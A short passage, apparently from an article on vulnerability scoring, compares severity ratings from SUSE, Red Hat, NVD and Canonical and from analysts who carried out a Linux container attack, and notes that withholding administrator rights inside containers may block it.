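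| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Analysts who carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

The analysts used Canonical's version of Linux, which may explain why they found the attack easy. But they also needed administrator rights inside the container, a condition that none of the published vectors fully reflects. Their score matches Red Hat's, but if the analysts are right, a company can block the attack by never giving its containers those rights. Under Red Hat's vector, this precaution makes no difference.
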